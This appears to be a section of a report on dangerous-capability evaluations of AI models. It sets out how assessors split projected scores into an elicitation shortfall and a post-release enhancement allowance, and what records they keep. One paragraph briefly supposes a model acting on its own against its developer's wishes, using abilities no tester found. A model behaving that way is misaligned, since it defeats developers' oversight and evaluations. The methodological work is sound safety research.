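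The stated budget should also include an amount of searching, such as 200 prompts or two weeks of work by three people, because the date of a prompt is weak evidence of whether the testers should have found it. A prompt that takes 5,000 tries to find then counts as an enhancement, because finding it would have exceeded the budget at the time.

An assessor considering several actors needs a separate calculation for each. A state agency might have a middle score of 52 when a lone criminal's is 48. Using the agency's shortfall of 12 with the criminal's enhancement of 7 would give a final score of 59, which applies to neither actor.

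### Nobody ever observes the middle score

The most serious objection to the formula is that nobody can measure F(w, M₀, B₀), because testers can't rule out a score higher than their best. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this limit is fundamental, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal.

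In the first results from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A later project called Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. An assessor who had only the first result would have had little reason to set the middle score near 71%. The budget also has to be part of F, because allowing more attempts in the new scaffold raised the score by 29 points.

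Fortunately, the projected score may not depend on the middle score. Suppose the assessor has good grounds for forecasting a final score of 55 but is unsure how much the testers missed:

| Assumed middle score | Shortfall | Enhancement | Projected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 4 | 11 | 55 |
| 48 | 8 | 7 | 55 |
| 52 | 12 | 3 | 55 |

Misplacing the split moves points from one allowance to the other without changing the total. But an assessor who cautiously takes the highest plausible figure for each allowance, 12 and 11, gets a projected score of 63, which crosses the threshold of 60. These two figures can't both be right, because a shortfall of 12 requires a middle score of 52 and an enhancement of 11 requires a middle score of 44. Caution about the final score is legitimate, but it should be applied to the forecast of that score so that it is counted only once.

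This reply is weaker if the assessor forecasts the enhancement as an increment. If earlier models gained 7 points in their first year, measured from a well-elicited score, an assessor who wrongly believes that the middle score is 44 will project 40 + 4 + 7 = 51, which is below a threshold of 52. The error in the shortfall carries through to the total. Forecasting the final score directly avoids this problem but may be harder, because most published studies report how much a method added to some baseline. The forecast also has to allow for the final score being an underestimate, since people a year later can overlook things too.

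Some evidence can narrow the range of possible middle scores. If a second team uses only the methods available at the cutoff and reaches 46, the middle score must be at least 46, chance aside. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer might argue that a model can't do serious harm in cyberattacks, treats supervised fine-tuning as evidence of adequate elicitation. If extensive fine-tuning adds almost nothing to the score, a much higher middle score is less likely, though still possible.

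Barnett and Thiergart also accept that misuse assessments have an easier target, because evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit. They doubt that current evaluations reach even that target. If the potential misuser is a nation state, evaluators may not know how capable it is, because that information is secret.

The objection largely stands for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. The relevant actor is then the model itself, which might use abilities that no human tester has found, and no team can claim to match its methods. An assessor can still write F for that case, but any number assigned to it would be mostly guesswork.

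### One allowance instead of two

A single allowance of 15 points, defined as the final score minus the measured score, can't count anything twice, and it is enough to decide whether this model will pass 60 during the year.

A single buffer for both allowances works less well when somebody has to interpret or update it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 25% for how well it explains the role of post-training enhancements in its capability assessments. The developer's framework mentions a "safety buffer", but the reviewers could say only that this "likely" refers to evaluations underestimating future capabilities because of later enhancements. They also wanted to know which enhancements the developer had considered and what forecasting it had done. Without that information, a buffer could contain either allowance, both, or the same gain counted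 twice.

The two parts also behave differently over time. These are the same model's scores at various points, assuming that methods available after six months can reach 52:

| Situation | Latest measured score | Best reachable now | Best reachable at the end of the year | Shortfall | Enhancement still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 40 | 48 | 55 | 8 | 7 |
| Two more weeks of testing | 46 | 48 | 55 | 2 | 7 |
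| Six months later, no re-test | 40 | 52 | 55 | 12 | 3 |
| Six months later, with a re-test | 50 | 52 | 55 | 2 | 3 |

The projected score is 55 in every row. More testing reduces the shortfall but does not change the enhancement. Without a re-test, enhancement becomes shortfall over time, as new methods become available that the testers haven't tried. If the assessor also extends the covered period by another six months, they need to add points to the enhancement allowance for those months.

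A fixed single allowance gives the wrong result for the second row. Two more weeks of testing raise the measured score to 46, and adding the old 15 points gives 61. The developer would cross the threshold of 60 because it had tested more carefully, which creates a perverse incentive to avoid careful testing. The assessor could reduce the allowance to 9, but only after working out that the extra testing had recovered 6 points of shortfall, which means using two allowances again.

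Estimating the size of each allowance also takes different evidence. The shortfall depends mainly on the testers and how hard they worked, while the enhancement depends more on the kind of model and on what other people are doing. The review of developers' frameworks notes that reasoning models leave more room for later improvement, because people can often raise their performance by using more computation when running them. A developer that switched to reasoning models but kept its old combined margin would probably underestimate the later gains, even if its testers were just as good.

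Another reason to keep the two allowances apart is that they call for different work. The European Code's examples of ways to monitor a model after release include checking public forums, software repositories and known malware, and offering bug bounties, which pay people for reporting problems. Davidson and colleagues think that monitoring a model's dangerous capabilities, and responding as they change, might reduce the need for both safety buffers and exhaustive testing of enhancements. That is plausible for a model on the developer's own servers, but monitoring is a poor reason to reduce either allowance for a model with published weights, because the developer can't withdraw them.

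### The date of a method is partly arbitrary

A method might become "known" when somebody has the idea, publishes a paper, releases working code, or first uses it on the model in question, and these dates can be months apart. Developers and criminals may also know methods they haven't published. Any rule that relies on a date will therefore assign some gains to the wrong allowance under somebody's definition of "known".

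Disagreement over where to draw the line between the two allowances doesn't change the projected score, as long as both allowances use the same line. If one person thinks the known scaffold was too obscure for the testers to find, its 3 points move from the elicitation allowance to the enhancement allowance. The allowances become 5 and 10, and the total remains 15.

The date also matters less often than it seems, because F is the best score from any combination of methods. For text-davinci-002 in April 2022, putting worked examples in the prompt was already a published method, and it gave a higher MultiArith score than "Let's think step by step" did, either alone or combined with the examples. The new phrase therefore didn't raise the best reachable score, and an assessor should have entered nothing for it under either heading. A new technique contributes to F only if it beats the best old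 one or improves the score when combined with it, though lists of new techniques encourage people to give each one its own points.

The more practical danger is having two cutoff dates. Testing takes time, and the European Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so testers will usually have to stop adding methods well before the release. Suppose they fix their list on 1 March, the developer releases the model on 1 May, and the forecasters predict what will happen "after release". Neither allowance covers methods published in March and April. If methods improve at a steady 7 points a year, this gap is a little over 1 point, but it could be much larger if somebody published an important scaffold in those two months. The enhancement period has to start on 1 March, when the shortfall period ends.

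Where the line between the two allowances falls affects who gets the blame. A missed scaffold looks like a poor forecast if the allowances are 5 for elicitation shortfall and 10 for post-release enhancement, but like poor testing if they are 8 and 7. An organisation that wants to learn from its mistakes should therefore choose the date rule before it sees the results, use the same rule for every model, and list any important methods that appeared close to the cutoff. A reasonable rule is to count a method as known once a public description is detailed enough for the testers to try it, or earlier if they knew about it privately.

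### What the assessor has to record

A later finding can be assigned to an allowance only if the assessor wrote down what the allowances meant. The necessary record is fairly short:

| Record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| The exact checkpoint, with a copy that the assessor can still run | Whether the gain came from the developer's update |
| The tasks, the scoring rule and full transcripts of the runs | Whether the test or the scoring changed |
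| The cutoff date for methods and the rule for dating them | Whether a method was known |
| Methods tried, including those that failed, and known methods not tried, with reasons | Whether the testers overlooked something or deliberately left it out |
| Tokens, attempts, rounds of interaction, temperature, money, staff time and amount of searching | Whether the gain was within the budget |
| The actor's skills, access to the weights or to fine-tuning, and means of recognising a success | Whose best score the assessor was estimating |
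| Failed runs that the assessor counted as successes, and any allowance inside the threshold | What the measured score and the threshold already include |
| The end of the covered period and the kinds of later method in the forecast | Whether the forecast was meant to cover the gain |
| The estimated middle and final scores, with the evidence for each | Whether one experiment supplied both allowances |

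Existing guidance already covers much of this. Signatories to the European Code must report how they ran and scored their evaluations and elicited the model. They must keep a detailed description of the evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office requests them. Five samples can help a reader understand a test but are not enough to re-score the whole evaluation, so the developer should keep the complete transcripts. Signatories must also keep a description of the model's architecture, but this does not replace a checkpoint that still runs.

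The *Safety case template* recommends giving the transcripts to an independent reviewer, along with a report on the elicitation. METR wants a summary of what went wrong in every run that evaluators mark as a failure, which would let a reviewer check whether the fault had an easy fix. It also wants evaluators to test their whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is reasonable. If they keep that model too, they can rerun it a year later, and a different score under the same procedure would suggest that something in the test had changed.

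The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly to avoid duplicating work. Negative results also help an assessor decide which allowance a later gain belongs to. If the testers tried a scaffold and it added nothing, a later success with the same scaffold might be due to a change in the checkpoint, the budget or the scaffold's setup. If the record doesn't mention the scaffold, the assessor can't tell whether anyone tried it.

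Public reports are starting to use standard formats. *STREAM* (2025), developed in consultation with 23 experts, proposes a standard for reporting evaluations and includes a three-page template. The standard is initially meant for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, has published best practice for third-party evaluators that covers the evaluation protocol and elicitation experiments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reporting with the European Code's requirements, and lists details such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests related to weapons. Readers can use such details to establish part of the elicitation budget. To assign a gain to one of the two allowances, they would also need the cutoff date, the actor and the methods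 that the forecast was meant to cover.

An assessor with a full record can work through a later finding in the same order as the formula. Suppose the assessor measured a score of 40 and set allowances of 8 and 7. Ten months after the assessment, somebody reports a score of 57 on the same tasks, using the version of the model then on sale.

1. The assessor first reproduces the result and confirms that the scoring hasn't changed. The score is again 57.
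2. Running the new method on the stored checkpoint gives 54. The other 3 points need the developer's updated weights, so they belong in the update's own assessment.
3. Running the stored checkpoint with only the methods public at the cutoff, within the original budget, gives 47. The original testers therefore missed at least 7 points.
4. The remaining 7 points, from 47 to 54, needed a tool and a dataset that appeared after the cutoff. They are enhancement, unless somebody later shows that the old methods could have reached more than 47.

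Both allowances were large enough, although the enhancement allowance has nothing left for the last two months of the year. Without the stored checkpoint, the assessor could not separate the update's 3 points from the enhancement, which would then look like 10 points. The forecasters would probably set the next allowance too high as a result.
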